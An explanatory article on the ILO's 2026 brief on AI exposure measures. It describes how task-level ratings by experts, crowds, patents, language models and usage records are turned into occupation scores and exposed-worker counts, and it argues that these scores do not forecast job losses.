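# The ILO's 2026 brief on AI exposure measures and why they do not forecast job losses

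## What the ILO brief says and what an exposure measure is

An AI exposure measure gives each occupation a score that estimates how much of its work AI could do or greatly speed up. Governments, unions and employers use these measures to identify which workers AI is likely to affect. In 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that sets international labour standards, published a short research brief on these measures. Its central claim is that the scores show where AI is technically able to perform tasks and "should not be used to forecast job losses".

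*Workers' exposure to AI: What indicators tell us – and what they don't* (2026) is an ILO brief by Rossana Merola, Ekkehard Ernst and Daniel Samaan of the ILO, Maria del Rio-Chanona of University College London, and Ole Teutloff of Oxford University. The cover is dated February 2026, but the brief reached the public in April, when the ILO announced it through its news service and newspapers covered it, including the Philippine Daily Tribune in *ILO flags limits of AI job exposure data*.

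The ILO produces exposure measures itself, so its brief is partly a guide to reading its own numbers. In May 2025 it launched a global index with NASK, a Polish research institute, and announced the result under the headline *One in four jobs at risk of being transformed by GenAI*. (GenAI is generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or computer code.) In the same month as the brief's warning, the ILO released another count, which found that around 11.5 million Vietnamese workers, roughly one in five, hold jobs potentially exposed to generative AI (*GenAI could transform millions of jobs in Việt Nam*, Việt Nam News, 2026).

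### One job, three questions

Most exposure measures are based on O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks, skills and abilities in each occupation. Its entry for *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* has 28 tasks, including reconciling records of bank transactions, matching order forms with invoices, preparing payroll, banking cash and cheques, and answering the telephone. A task is a single piece of work, and an occupation is a category of people who do roughly the same set of tasks. This occupation had about 1.5 million jobs in the United States in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*.

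Exposure measures start with individual tasks. The most widely used definition comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a paper led by researchers at OpenAI. Under this definition, a task is exposed if access to a large language model (the type of AI behind ChatGPT), or to software built on one, would at least halve the time a person needs for it without lowering the quality. Reconciling bank records plausibly meets that test, but carrying cash to the bank does not. The occupation's score is the average across its tasks, and it applies to all 1.5 million jobs, even though clerks' actual duties vary from firm to firm.

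Adoption, which is separate from exposure, means that a firm or worker uses AI for the task. A firm may leave an exposed task unchanged because its invoices arrive on paper or its owner wants a person to check every payment.

If the firm adopts the software, it might reconcile the accounts overnight and leave the clerk to spend the morning on the entries that failed to match. This is augmentation, because AI has helped with a task and the clerk still has the job. If the firm had four clerks and now needs three, the result is displacement, even if the firm dismisses nobody and just leaves a vacancy unfilled. Before adoption, the exposure score is the same in both cases. Eloundou and colleagues state that their measure is a proxy for economic impact "without distinguishing between labor-augmenting or labor-displacing effects".

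There are therefore three separate questions: whether AI can do a task, whether anyone uses it for that task, and what happens to the job. Raters answer the first by judging descriptions of work. Answering the second requires surveys of firms and workers, or records of what people do with AI products, and answering the third requires employment statistics. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025), a study of AI in government offices, says exposure is "neither adoption nor an employment outcome".

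Figures that Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, published in March 2026 show how far exposure ratings can differ from actual use. One task in the Eloundou data is authorising drug refills and passing prescription information to pharmacies. The raters marked it as fully exposed, and Anthropic's researchers think the rating is right, but they had not observed anyone using Claude for it. Across computing and mathematical occupations, the ratings imply that AI could speed up 94% of tasks, while Anthropic's measure of actual use covered 33%. The true gap is probably smaller, because the lower figure counts only one company's product and gives half weight to uses in which a person stays involved. Still, a gap can arise, as with drug refills, because law, software and the need for human checks can each hold back a use that is technically easy.

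On the third question, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of bookkeeping clerks will fall by 6% between 2025 and 2035, a loss of 85,600 jobs. This is a forecast because it has a direction, a size and a date, so anyone can check in 2035 whether it was right. An exposure score has none of these. A high score for bookkeeping is compatible with a 6% fall, a 60% fall or growth. A projected decline can't be used to infer exposure either, because it doesn't by itself show how much of the decline is due to AI.

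### What the authors found

Merola and her co-authors compared leading exposure measures and found that they differ on which workers are exposed. Older measures, designed around earlier kinds of automation, rank lower-paid workers in routine jobs as the most exposed. Newer ones, designed around what AI can do, give higher scores to better-paid "brain work". Business, finance, computing, mathematics and education score highest in the newer measures. Office support and sales also score fairly high, but scores vary more within those groups.

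Their other main finding is that AI can also affect workers whose own tasks it cannot do. Occupations form a network, linked by shared skills and by the moves people make between jobs, and the highly exposed ones tend to be near its centre. If accountants or paralegals lose work, some will look for jobs in auditing, compliance or office administration, and the people already in those fields will face more competition. Manual, care and craft jobs are at the edge of the network and have fewer such links. An occupation's own score does not measure competition from displaced workers, which is a reason not to treat the scores as a simple list of safe and unsafe jobs, even if every score is accurate.

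The ILO brief then sets out five limits that apply to every exposure measure, whatever the method behind it:

1. Raters score tasks as people do them today, although a powerful technology may remove those tasks, rearrange them or create new ones.
2. The scores leave out the wider economy, including wages, the cost of adopting AI and the extra demand that cheaper production can create.
3. The fact that AI can perform a task does not mean that firms will adopt it, because adoption also depends on institutions, ethics, infrastructure and organisation.
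4. Every score contains somebody's expectations, whether the rater is an expert, a worker or a language model.
5. Most measures rest on American data, and people with the same job title may do different work elsewhere, especially in developing countries.

According to the ILO brief, researchers also disagree on what exposure means. Some treat it as a risk of automation, others as a potential for augmentation, and others simply as a potential for change.

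The first limit, that task lists are static, can cause errors in either direction, and it's hard to say in advance which error will be larger. In the main text, Merola and her co-authors argue that static lists tend to overstate the threat, since raters may be scoring tasks that will soon no longer exist. A footnote gives the opposite case. Typewriter mechanics cleaned typebars, aligned keys and replaced springs. No one ever built a robot to do this, but the work disappeared when offices replaced typewriters with computers. A measure of which tasks a machine could perform would have rated these mechanics as fairly safe.

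### What "exposure" means

The unnumbered limit at the end of the list matters more than its position suggests, because the meaning of all the other findings depends on how exposure is defined. Three papers that appeared between December 2025 and August 2026 each define it differently. In *The Capability Ladder* (2026), a paper on training students for work with AI, an occupation is exposed if it relies on abilities that AI is advancing. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026), which compares countries, defines exposure as the working time that current AI could save. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* uses the share of a task's substantive content that current AI could perform. A bookkeeping clerk's routine correspondence draws on writing ability, so it counts as exposed under the first definition. Under the second, the answer depends on how many hours letters take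 up, and under the third on how much of a letter AI can write without the clerk. "High exposure" could therefore mean something different in each paper.

The brief's first key point also treats exposure as automation. It describes exposure indicators as estimates of how far AI can "substitute for humans in specific tasks", which is a narrower meaning than Eloundou and colleagues intended.

The same slip occurs in the longer work from which the brief derives, a review of research on AI and employment written by the same five people. *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a preprint dated 22 September 2025, in one passage places the Eloundou measure among those that concentrate on AI's potential to replace human labour. Eloundou and colleagues had expressly declined to separate replacement from assistance. A ministry official with a spreadsheet of scores is unlikely to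 keep the meanings apart when even specialists who warn against mixing them can do so.

The review is much broader than the brief, covering economic theory, exposure measures, experiments on productivity, and early evidence on hiring and employment. The brief mainly condenses the part on exposure measures, so it explains why the scores are not forecasts but does not report what the review found about actual jobs. The two also list the limits of the measures differently. The review's fifth limit is the lack of an agreed meaning, which it presents as a consequence of the other four, and it discusses the dependence on American data separately. The brief lists the dependence on American data fifth and puts the lack of an agreed meaning at the end.

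The review and the brief also differ in standing. The review has a disclaimer that its views belong to the authors and "do not necessarily represent ILO views or ILO policy". The brief is an ILO publication, and in the April announcement the organisation gives the caution as its own. Still, the brief's conclusion recommends what the ILO "should encourage governments" to do, which is how researchers advise an institution. Calling the brief a policy agreed by the ILO's member states would overstate its standing.

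### Whether the brief contradicts itself

The ILO brief's introduction is in tension with its conclusion and key points. The brief says in its introduction that exposure measures "help forecast automation risks" and help set priorities for spending on retraining. In its conclusion, it rejects using the same measures to forecast job losses, and in its key points it denies that they can predict reskilling needs.

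Distinguishing tasks from jobs resolves part of the conflict between the introduction and the conclusion. A forecast that software will take over bank reconciliation is not a forecast that bookkeeping clerks will lose their jobs, so one could accept both sentences. But "forecast" is still not quite the right word, because whether a task is automated depends on adoption, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues are clear in the review that exposure measures don't indicate how likely adoption is. A score only marks a task that AI could take over, so by their own reasoning, "identify where automation is possible" would have been the accurate phrase.

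The ILO's April announcement cautions against interpreting the measures "on their own" as predictions of job losses or labour market outcomes. This qualification makes the warning weaker but easier to defend. It also resolves the retraining problem, because the brief's conclusion allows governments to use exposure scores in planning for skills once they combine them with data on employment and AI use. The Daily Tribune quoted the unqualified sentence from the conclusion, while Digital Watch, in *ILO warns against treating AI exposure indicators as job-loss forecasts*, described a warning against "stand-alone" forecasts.

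The weaker version fits the reasons given in the brief. The limits it lists show that job losses also depend on things the scores leave out, but not that exposure is irrelevant. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), who work at the AI company Cohere's research lab, cite the brief in *AI Exposure Scores* and reach much the same position about the Eloundou scores, which they call "signals, not forecasts". They argue that a forecasting model works forward from causes to effects, whereas an exposure score describes what one AI system could do at one moment.

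There is also a little evidence for it. Anthropic compared exposure with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections for 2024 to 2034 and found no correlation when it used the Eloundou scores alone. When it added records of actual use, projected growth was 0.6 points lower for every 10 percentage points of additional coverage. The effect is slight, and the comparison is with official projections rather than actual job losses, but the direction is what the announcement would lead one to expect.

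The ILO proposes using exposure scores not as forecasts but as "early warning indicators" for occupations where the content of the work is likely to change. This is still a prediction, though a more modest one, and it needs its own evidence. Some comes from Anthropic, which found that 97% of the tasks for which it observed people using Claude were ones the Eloundou ratings had marked as feasible, with or without extra software. Only about half of all tasks in the Eloundou data have that mark, so the ratings did far better than chance at identifying where use would appear. A low score was good evidence that people were not yet using AI for a task, but many tasks marked as feasible also showed little or no use.

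The same caution applies to reassuring statements. When the ILO launched its 2025 index, it said that exposed jobs were most likely to be transformed, not replaced. That prediction may well be right, but exposure scores alone cannot establish whether jobs will be lost or kept.

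## How each task is rated

Almost no exposure measure is based on giving AI the tasks and checking the results, since O*NET alone lists some 19,000 tasks. Instead, researchers have asked people or language models to judge a one-line description of each task, or have looked for indirect evidence such as patents. The ILO brief sorts these methods into three groups: expert judgement, patents, and ratings by generative AI. The grouping doesn't show that raters in different studies answered different questions, which matters at least as much as who or what did the rating.

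### Experts and crowds

The best-known early measure rated whole occupations rather than tasks. In *The future of employment* (2017), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne asked machine-learning experts to label some occupations as automatable or not with technology that existed or that they could foresee within roughly two decades. Frey and Osborne then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. It used O*NET's data on skills and tasks to estimate the probability of automation for the remaining occupations. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe the method in their review and list the "bottlenecks" that Frey and Osborne expected to hold automation back: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence.

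This method gives each occupation a single score, so a bookkeeping clerk's score can't show that bank reconciliation is easier to automate than a trip to the bank. It's also unclear how often the classifier was right. A more serious weakness is that it could only extend the experts' beliefs to more occupations. As the ILO brief points out, experts at the time assumed that AI would not be able to do most creative, social and non-routine mental work. Newer measures rank writing and analysis among the most exposed kinds of work.

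In 2018, Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock shifted the rating from occupations to individual tasks. They asked a crowd of workers, who knew the tasks according to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, how far machine learning could perform each one. They then averaged the answers, giving important tasks more weight, to score each occupation's "suitability for machine learning". The scores vary little, running only from 2.60 to 3.55 on a five-point scale across the 750 occupations that Eloundou and colleagues later used for comparison. Most jobs contain both suitable and unsuitable tasks, so averaging pulls nearly all the scores towards the middle. Relying on these raters was also a weakness, because people who know a job well may still overrate the technology out of fear, or underrate it because they have never used it.

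Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans, in a series of papers from 2018 onwards, rated abilities instead. O*NET records how important each of a fixed list of abilities is to an occupation, from inductive reasoning to arm-hand steadiness. The first input was an assessment of AI's progress in applications such as image recognition and language modelling, from experts at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The second came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, who judged how closely each application related to each ability. In symbols, the procedure that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe amounts to this:

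$$A_j = \sum_i p_i\, r_{ij} \qquad\qquad E_k = \frac{\sum_j w_{jk}\, A_j}{\sum_j w_{jk}}$$

Here $p_i$ is progress in application $i$, $r_{ij}$ is how closely that application relates to ability $j$, and $A_j$ is that ability's resulting exposure. The weight $w_{jk}$ is the importance of ability $j$ in occupation $k$, and $E_k$ is the occupation's score. As an invented example, suppose inductive reasoning has an exposure of 0.8 and arm-hand steadiness 0.2. If the weights for an accountant are 4 for reasoning and 1 for steadiness, the accountant scores 0.68. A welder with the weights reversed scores 0.32.

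This procedure assesses a task such as bank reconciliation only through the abilities it requires, and it links those abilities to AI using the general impressions of a crowd. The scores also change little in response to new technology. Felten and his co-authors recalculated them for generative AI in 2023, but Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Generative AI and Jobs*, the paper behind the ILO's own index, that the update caused no major shift in which occupations were exposed. This may be because most desk jobs need much the same abilities, whichever AI application is advancing.

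### Matching patents to tasks

In a 2020 working paper, Michael Webb used patents instead of a panel of raters to measure exposure. He searched for patents using keywords such as "neural network" and extracted verb-noun pairs from their titles. For example, a title about using a neural network to diagnose disease would yield (diagnose, disease). He extracted pairs from O*NET's task descriptions in the same way. The more a task's pairs overlapped with those in the patents, the higher its exposure. He then weighted tasks by importance to calculate each occupation's score. Webb produced separate scores for AI, software and robots, each from 1 to 100.

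One advantage of this method is that anyone can inspect the pair behind a high score, and there is often reason to object to it. A patented system that diagnoses one disease from one kind of scan produces the same pair as all of a doctor's diagnostic work, including examining and talking with the patient. A clerk's bank reconciliation would yield something like (reconcile, record), and if few AI patents have those words in their titles, the task scores low even if AI can do it.

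Later researchers, including Prytkova and colleagues and Septiandri and colleagues in 2024, compared whole passages using language software that places texts with similar meanings close together. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues consider this more accurate than matching word pairs but harder to interpret, because it is hard to see why a given task and patent match.

Both versions still require judgement, because someone has to decide which patents count as AI. Patents are also an unreliable record of what AI can do. Many patented inventions never reach commercial scale, and the ILO brief notes that many important applications of AI have no patent protection. A general-purpose chatbot may therefore be able to do a task that matches no patent title.

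### The 2023 rubric

Eloundou and colleagues went back to rating tasks one at a time, using a rubric, or written set of marking instructions. Raters had to imagine a worker of average expertise with a laptop and OpenAI's most powerful language model. The model could take in 2,000 words of text and had no information about the past year except what the worker supplied. Work counted as equal in quality if whoever received it would not notice or care that the worker had used AI. Raters then put each task into one of four classes.

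| Class | Test | Example from the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| E0: no exposure | The model does not halve the time at equal quality, or the task needs a high degree of human interaction | An inspector repairs equipment after finding a defect |
| E1: direct exposure | The model alone at least halves the time | A computer scientist applies theory to create new technology |
| E2: exposure through added software | The model alone may not be enough, but it is easy to imagine software built on it that would halve the time | An allergist prescribes antihistamines |
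| E3: exposure through images | The model needs a system that can read and create images | Reading text from PDFs |

The researchers merged E2 and E3 in their analysis. Their usual score for a task, called β (beta), is 1 for E1, 0.5 for the merged class and 0 for E0. Exposure in E2 depends on extra software or access to a firm's systems. Bank reconciliation would probably belong there, because the software needs access to the firm's ledger before it can save much time.

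In Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, between two-thirds and three-quarters of the exposed tasks depended on additional software that the rater had to imagine. Human raters put about 15% of tasks in E1 and 47% in all the exposed classes combined. The figures from GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, were 14% and 56%.

The E2 class also includes many of the doubtful cases. Eloundou and colleagues report that raters often had trouble with tasks where many people would have to change their habits, where rules or norms call for human judgement, and where another technology already does the job. The rubric gives a worked example of each kind, all labelled E2: negotiating contracts, prescribing medication and booking a restaurant table. According to the note on negotiation, many people would first have to accept the new tools. Raters who followed these examples would have counted a task as exposed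 despite obstacles that could prevent anyone from using AI for it.

Eloundou and colleagues call the requirement to halve the time "somewhat arbitrary" and say they chose it because raters could easily understand it. They also set the threshold fairly high because they expected real savings to fall short of the estimates.

People and GPT-4 rated slightly different things. The human raters mostly judged O*NET's 2,087 "detailed work activities", which are more general than tasks and often apply to several occupations. The researchers labelled the plainly physical activities themselves. Contractors experienced in reviewing the output of OpenAI's models labelled the rest and some of the tasks, mostly without knowing which occupation an activity belonged to. This led to some odd results. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier who cashes cheques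 in person and an online merchant who emails confirmations, though a language model is far more useful to the merchant.

GPT-4 avoided that problem because it rated all 19,265 tasks together with their occupations. But the researchers had adjusted its instructions until its answers agreed better with a sample of their own labels. Some of its later agreement with the human raters therefore results from this adjustment, and is weaker evidence than agreement between independent raters would be. The human raters knew language models well but did not come from a wide range of occupations, and Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that reliable labels would need people who know the work.

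### The brief's version of the test

According to the ILO brief, Eloundou and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it could perform tasks "at least as well as a human" and in "half the time". This looser wording, like the brief's first key point, treats exposure as automation, with AI doing the work in the worker's place, whereas the rubric concerns a worker who has access to AI. The allergist's prescription counts as exposed under the rubric, even though a human must still make the final decision, according to the accompanying note. It would not count under the brief's wording, since the model could not do the task without the doctor.

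In practice, a task that passes one test may often pass the other, despite their different wording. When Eloundou and colleagues checked their own labels, they found that whether the software could halve the time a task took corresponded closely to whether it could do the core of the task or nearly all of it.

The brief also omits the human raters, whose ratings are the main results of the 2023 paper, and puts the method under the heading "GenAI-based self-assessment". GPT-4 was not exactly assessing itself, since the rubric described a model with set limits and GPT-4 judged what a worker could do with that model. The brief's point that models may overestimate their own abilities is reasonable for the method in general but applies only partly here. The same is true of the criticism by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues that human experts have not validated ratings of this kind. Eloundou and colleagues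 did compare GPT-4's answers with people's, though those people were experts in language models and not in the jobs.

In 2023 Kogan and colleagues instead asked ChatGPT separately whether AI could do a task alone and whether it could do it with human help, so their scores distinguish two possibilities that the rubric combines. In *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi kept the four classes but rewrote the rubric for current systems. Their raters must assume a chatbot that can plan, browse the web and use ordinary office software through the worker's own account, but has no special connection to the firm's internal systems. E1 therefore covers more than it did in 2023, when the assumed model could only exchange text.

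Seven language models with publicly downloadable weights rated 18,796 combinations of task and occupation for the new index. Each model received up to five relevant passages from news and research, along with O*NET data on working conditions, such as how much responsibility the job carries for other people's safety. It then had to divide the task into two to five parts and base its label on the part that takes up most of the time. For example, if a clerk preparing payroll spends most of the time chasing colleagues for missing timesheets, faster arithmetic would not make the task exposed. The models also had to give reasons, which makes their labels easier to check than GPT-4's unexplained ratings from 2023. However, the evidence they received is not neutral, and Mouchel and colleagues warn that news reports about AI can be promotional.

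### The ILO's own index

The brief lists the ILO's 2025 index among the measures based on generative AI, with a note that it also uses a survey and expert review. Gmyrek and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means generative AI cannot automate the task and 1 means it could do the task without a human operator. If AI cuts a clerk's report from an hour to 25 minutes but the clerk has to work on it throughout, the report is fully exposed under the 2023 rubric but only partly automatable on the ILO's scale. A score of 0.5 therefore means different things in the two indexes. The ILO's scale is closer than the rubric is to the brief's description of exposure as the ability to "substitute for humans".

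The ILO compares countries with the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO), whose documentation lists only 3,265 tasks. For more detail, Gmyrek and colleagues used Poland's national classification, which has 29,753 tasks in 2,541 occupations and fits into the ISCO structure. They first had three language models score every Polish task, but the scores differed. Google's Gemini Flash 1.5 placed most tasks either below 0.25 or above 0.6, while two OpenAI models used more of the range. The researchers could not tell which scores were accurate, so they collected human judgements.

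The researchers recruited 1,640 working people in Poland to rate a representative sample of 2,861 tasks. Each person saw 35 tasks from their own broad occupational group and moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how far generative AI could automate each one. After removing "don't know" answers and people who gave too many of them, the researchers had 52,558 ratings, or about 18 per task.

Workers are worth asking because they know the work, but the occupational groups were too broad to ensure that they rated tasks they knew. ISCO has nine such groups outside the armed forces, and "professionals" includes both accountants and actors. For 91.5% of the tasks, respondents did not report doing anything similar in their own jobs. Half of the respondents had never used generative AI, and another quarter used it only a few times a year. Many ratings must therefore have come from people who knew little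 about either the task or the technology. Gmyrek and colleagues treat the survey as a starting point. They considered giving more weight to better-informed respondents, but had too few of them and no sound way to decide whose opinion was more credible.

Next, specialists from the ILO, NASK and the Polish labour ministry reviewed 608 of the tasks. The researchers chose people who knew labour markets, on the grounds that technologists tend to overstate what technology can do in a workplace. The specialists saw the average survey score for each task and either kept it or entered a new one. Seeing that score first may have biased their answers towards it, but they still made large changes. They cut the score for a welding task from 0.43 to 0.05 and raised the score for preparing household budget estimates from 0.37 to 0.64. The survey's score for welding suggests that some respondents were thinking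 of robots rather than software that produces text and images.

Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5, then reconciled the differing scores. Their instructions described the survey respondents as having practical knowledge of the work and the specialists as having theoretical knowledge of technology and labour markets, so that the models would not automatically favour the specialists. The final score was the average of the two models' answers. For keeping records of children's classes, the survey score was 0.16, the specialists' score was 0.43 and the final score was 0.30. The two models' scores had a correlation of 0.96 (the maximum is 1), but this is less impressive than it sounds because both models were given the same two human scores and usually chose a number in or near a narrow range.

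The same models adjusted the scores of the other 2,253 tasks in the sample, using similar tasks from the expert review as a guide. Gmyrek and colleagues then used the 2,861 finished scores to extend the index to tasks that no respondent had rated. For each new task, a language model received the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring examples, plus the 30 closest in meaning. When tested on tasks held back from the examples, its scores differed from the finished ones by an average of 0.05 to 0.07. The model then scored all the ISCO tasks, and the researchers reviewed 364 whose scores had changed by more than a quarter since the ILO's first index in 2023. They settled the 64 hardest cases by discussion, then had the model score the full Polish list.

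The small errors in the test show that the model could reproduce the panel's judgement on tasks the panel had not seen, but not that the judgement was right. Specialists looked at 608 tasks in the main review, and the model used their views, combined with those of survey respondents, to rate more than 30,000. If the specialists were too cautious about office work, for instance, the whole index would be too cautious about it as well.

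Finally, the researchers sorted occupations into groups they call gradients, based on the average (μ) and standard deviation (σ) of each occupation's task scores. The average counts every task equally, and the standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread around it.

| Group | Rule |
|---|---|
| Gradient 4 (highest exposure) | μ is at least 0.6, and μ − σ is at least 0.5 |
| Gradient 3 | μ is from 0.5 up to 0.6, and μ + σ is at least 0.5 |
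| Gradient 2 | μ is from 0.4 up to 0.5, and μ + σ is at least 0.5 |
| Gradient 1 | μ is below 0.4, and μ + σ is at least 0.5 |
| Minimal exposure | μ is below 0.5 and μ + σ is above 0.4, but the occupation fits no gradient |
| Not exposed | None of the above |

Accounting and bookkeeping clerks are in Gradient 4, along with data entry clerks and typists. At the lower end, the spread of an occupation's task scores can matter as much as their average. For example, an occupation with an average of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.20 is in Gradient 1 because the two add up to 0.55. With a standard deviation of 0.10, the sum would be 0.45 and the occupation would have only minimal exposure. The idea is that a job with a few highly automatable tasks will change more than one whose tasks are all slightly automatable.

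The published rules also leave a gap. An occupation with an average of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.15 is too varied for Gradient 4, and its average is too high for any other group, so under a literal reading of the table it would count as not exposed. The ISCO data may contain no such occupation, but a country that applied the rules to its own list of tasks could find one.

### Tests and records of use

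Unlike all these methods, the Remote Labor Index tests AI by having it do the work. Lund and colleagues describe the index in their survey of newer measures. Its creators gave real projects from remote professional work to AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. The agents of 2025 completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably. This test is much harder than the 2023 rubric because an agent must finish a whole project alone, while the rubric only requires AI to save a worker time on one task. The index covers only work that people can do remotely.

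Records of what people do with AI products are cheaper to collect and cover far more tasks, but the ILO brief's three groups leave them out. This omission is defensible because the brief is about estimates made before AI has had its effects, and records of use are evidence of adoption. Still, Anthropic calls its own measure "observed exposure", and a reader who knows only the brief's scheme would be unable to classify it.

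Anthropic's measure combines O*NET's task list, the 2023 ratings and records of how people use Claude. Mouchel and colleagues write out the score of a task $i$ like this:

$$r_i = \mathbf{1}\{u_i \ge 100\} \times \mathbf{1}\{\beta_i \ge 0.5\} \times \alpha_i$$

Each bold 1 equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The first condition is that Anthropic observed at least 100 work-related uses of Claude for the task ($u_i$), or about 0.0025% of the traffic, which implies around four million observations in total. The second is that the task's 2023 rating ($\beta_i$) was at least 0.5, meaning any class except E0. The last term, $\alpha_i$, ranges from 0.5 if people only use Claude to help with the task to 1 if they hand it over completely. A task that meets both conditions scores between 0.5 and 1, and every other task scores 0. Anthropic then averages the scores across an occupation's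 tasks, weighted by the time each task takes. Computer programmers have the highest coverage, at 75%.

The scores are based on records from August and November 2025, which include conversations with Claude and requests sent to it by other software. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) lists several judgment calls, such as how much use is enough to count and how much less weight to give use that only assists a worker. The company tried many alternatives and found that the ranking of occupations barely changed, but these tests can't show whether Claude's users are typical of people who use AI at work.

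The condition on the 2023 rating causes a different problem. A task that raters put in E0 in 2023 scores 0 however often people now use Claude for it. This has little effect at present, because nearly all the use that Anthropic has recorded is for tasks that the raters marked as feasible. The effect could grow, though, since the ratings reflect what language models could do in early 2023, and new uses are likely to appear in tasks that were out of reach then. To find tasks that the 2023 raters wrongly dismissed, researchers can use the unfiltered records but not the finished scores.

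A score of 0 is hard to interpret for other reasons too. Only 7.6% of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues could match to Anthropic's data score above 0. The rest may be tasks that AI cannot do, that people do not yet use it for, or that they do with another AI product. Lawyers, for example, may use specialised legal services, which Claude's usage data does not cover. When Mouchel and colleagues adjusted their own index to fit Claude's usage, they used their models' ratings to help decide which zeros to treat as meaningful. They also published an unadjusted version, because the adjusted one reflects how a single company's users behave.

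Microsoft researchers built a similar measure from conversations with Copilot, the company's AI assistant. *Working with AI* (2025), by Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, starts from O*NET's "intermediate work activities", which are broader than tasks and common to many occupations. An activity counts as covered if it makes up at least 0.05% of the activity in the conversations. Covered activities count equally however common they are in the conversations, so that popular consumer uses do not dominate the results. The score also reflects how often Copilot completes what the user wants and how much of the activity it can handle, and it gives more weight to activities that matter more in the occupation.

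The researchers calculate this score twice, once for what the user is trying to achieve and once for what Copilot does, and normally report the average. If a clerk asks how to reconcile an account, the clerk's goal is to reconcile it, while Copilot explains the procedure. The separate scores give some indication of whether AI is helping with an activity or performing it, but the average hides this difference. The activities are also broad, which causes the same problem as with the cashier and the online merchant. One activity can include both physical and non-physical tasks, so the researchers have to correct the second score for physical work that Copilot cannot do.

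Judging completion is the least certain step. A language model reads each conversation and decides whether Copilot did what the user wanted. In a check on a separate set of conversations, its agreement with human readers was 0.29 on one comparison and 0.12 on another, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The human readers' agreement with one another was only 0.25.

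## How task ratings become a count of exposed workers

A headline such as "one in four jobs exposed" comes from two calculations. Researchers first combine the ratings of an occupation's tasks into a single score. They then choose a cut-off and count everyone in an occupation that scores above it. Both calculations involve choices that don't depend on what AI can do, and some of these choices change the total by tens of millions of workers.

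### From tasks to an occupation's score

The formula that Mouchel and colleagues use is a weighted sum:

$$S_k = \sum_i \pi_{ik}\,\beta_{ik}$$

Here $S_k$ is the score of occupation $k$, $\beta_{ik}$ is the rating of task $i$, and $\pi_{ik}$ is the share of working time spent on that task. The shares add up to 1. Directly exposed tasks are rated 1 and unexposed tasks 0. Tasks in between get a rating δ (delta) between 0 and 1, which researchers usually set at 0.5. Most of these tasks have integration-dependent exposure, meaning they need extra software or access to a firm's systems.

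Take an invented bookkeeper who spends 40% of the time on directly exposed tasks, 30% on integration-dependent tasks and 30% on unexposed ones. With half credit for the middle group, the score is:

$$0.40 \times 1 + 0.30 \times 0.5 + 0.30 \times 0 = 0.55$$

If the cut-off is 0.5, bookkeeping counts as an exposed occupation. With quarter credit instead of half, the middle term shrinks from 0.15 to 0.075 and the score falls to 0.475, so the occupation drops out even though the work, the AI and the raters' judgements are the same. The cut-off applies to the whole occupation, so if these were the real figures for the United States, all 1.5 million bookkeeping clerks would leave the count.

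A score of 0.55 doesn't mean that a bookkeeper has a 55% chance of dismissal or that 55% of bookkeepers will lose their jobs. It also isn't the share of the job that AI will take over, as Mouchel and colleagues note about their own index. This bookkeeper spends 16 hours of a 40-hour week on directly exposed tasks, and halving that time would save eight hours. If the firm also bought the software for the middle group of tasks, it could save at least another six.

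Quite different jobs can have the same score. A second bookkeeper who spends 10% of the time on directly exposed tasks and 90% on integration-dependent ones also scores 0.55, though AI without extra software could speed up very little of this person's work. With quarter credit for integration-dependent tasks, the second bookkeeper's score falls much further, to 0.325.

The time shares are estimates too. O\*NET surveys workers about how relevant each task is to their job and how often they do it, and Mouchel and colleagues use shares that two of them derived from the answers. Anthropic asked Claude to estimate how long each task takes. Eloundou and colleagues gave core tasks more weight than supplementary ones and didn't use time. For the ILO's index, Gmyrek and colleagues weighted all tasks equally, because neither ISCO nor the Polish classification records how often people do a task or how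 much it matters. They list this as a limitation, and it could matter a good deal for a job with many small chores. Suppose the first bookkeeper's job description has ten tasks, of which three are directly exposed, two are integration-dependent and five are unexposed errands that each take little time. Equal weighting gives 0.40 instead of 0.55.

### From scores to a headcount

The second calculation adds up employment:

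$$N = \sum_k L_k \times \mathbf{1}\{S_k > c\}$$

$L_k$ is the number of people in occupation $k$, $c$ is the cut-off, and the bold 1 equals 1 for occupations that score above the cut-off and 0 for the rest. If the cut-off is 0.5, occupations scoring 0.51 and 0.95 both add all their workers to the total, while an occupation scoring 0.49 adds none.

The number of workers counted as exposed depends heavily on the cut-off. Lund and colleagues recount the best-known figures from the 2023 ratings: about 80% of US workers are in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, but only 19% are in occupations with at least half. Both figures are correct, so a journalist can report that AI affects most of the workforce or less than a fifth of it without misquoting the figures.

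Mouchel and colleagues kept the cut-off at 0.5 and varied δ instead, using the 2023 scores and both the adjusted and unadjusted versions of their own index. The table shows how many US workers, in millions, are in occupations above the cut-off.

| Credit for integration-dependent tasks (δ) | 2023 scores | New index, unadjusted | New index, adjusted to Claude usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
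| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 (usual choice) | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

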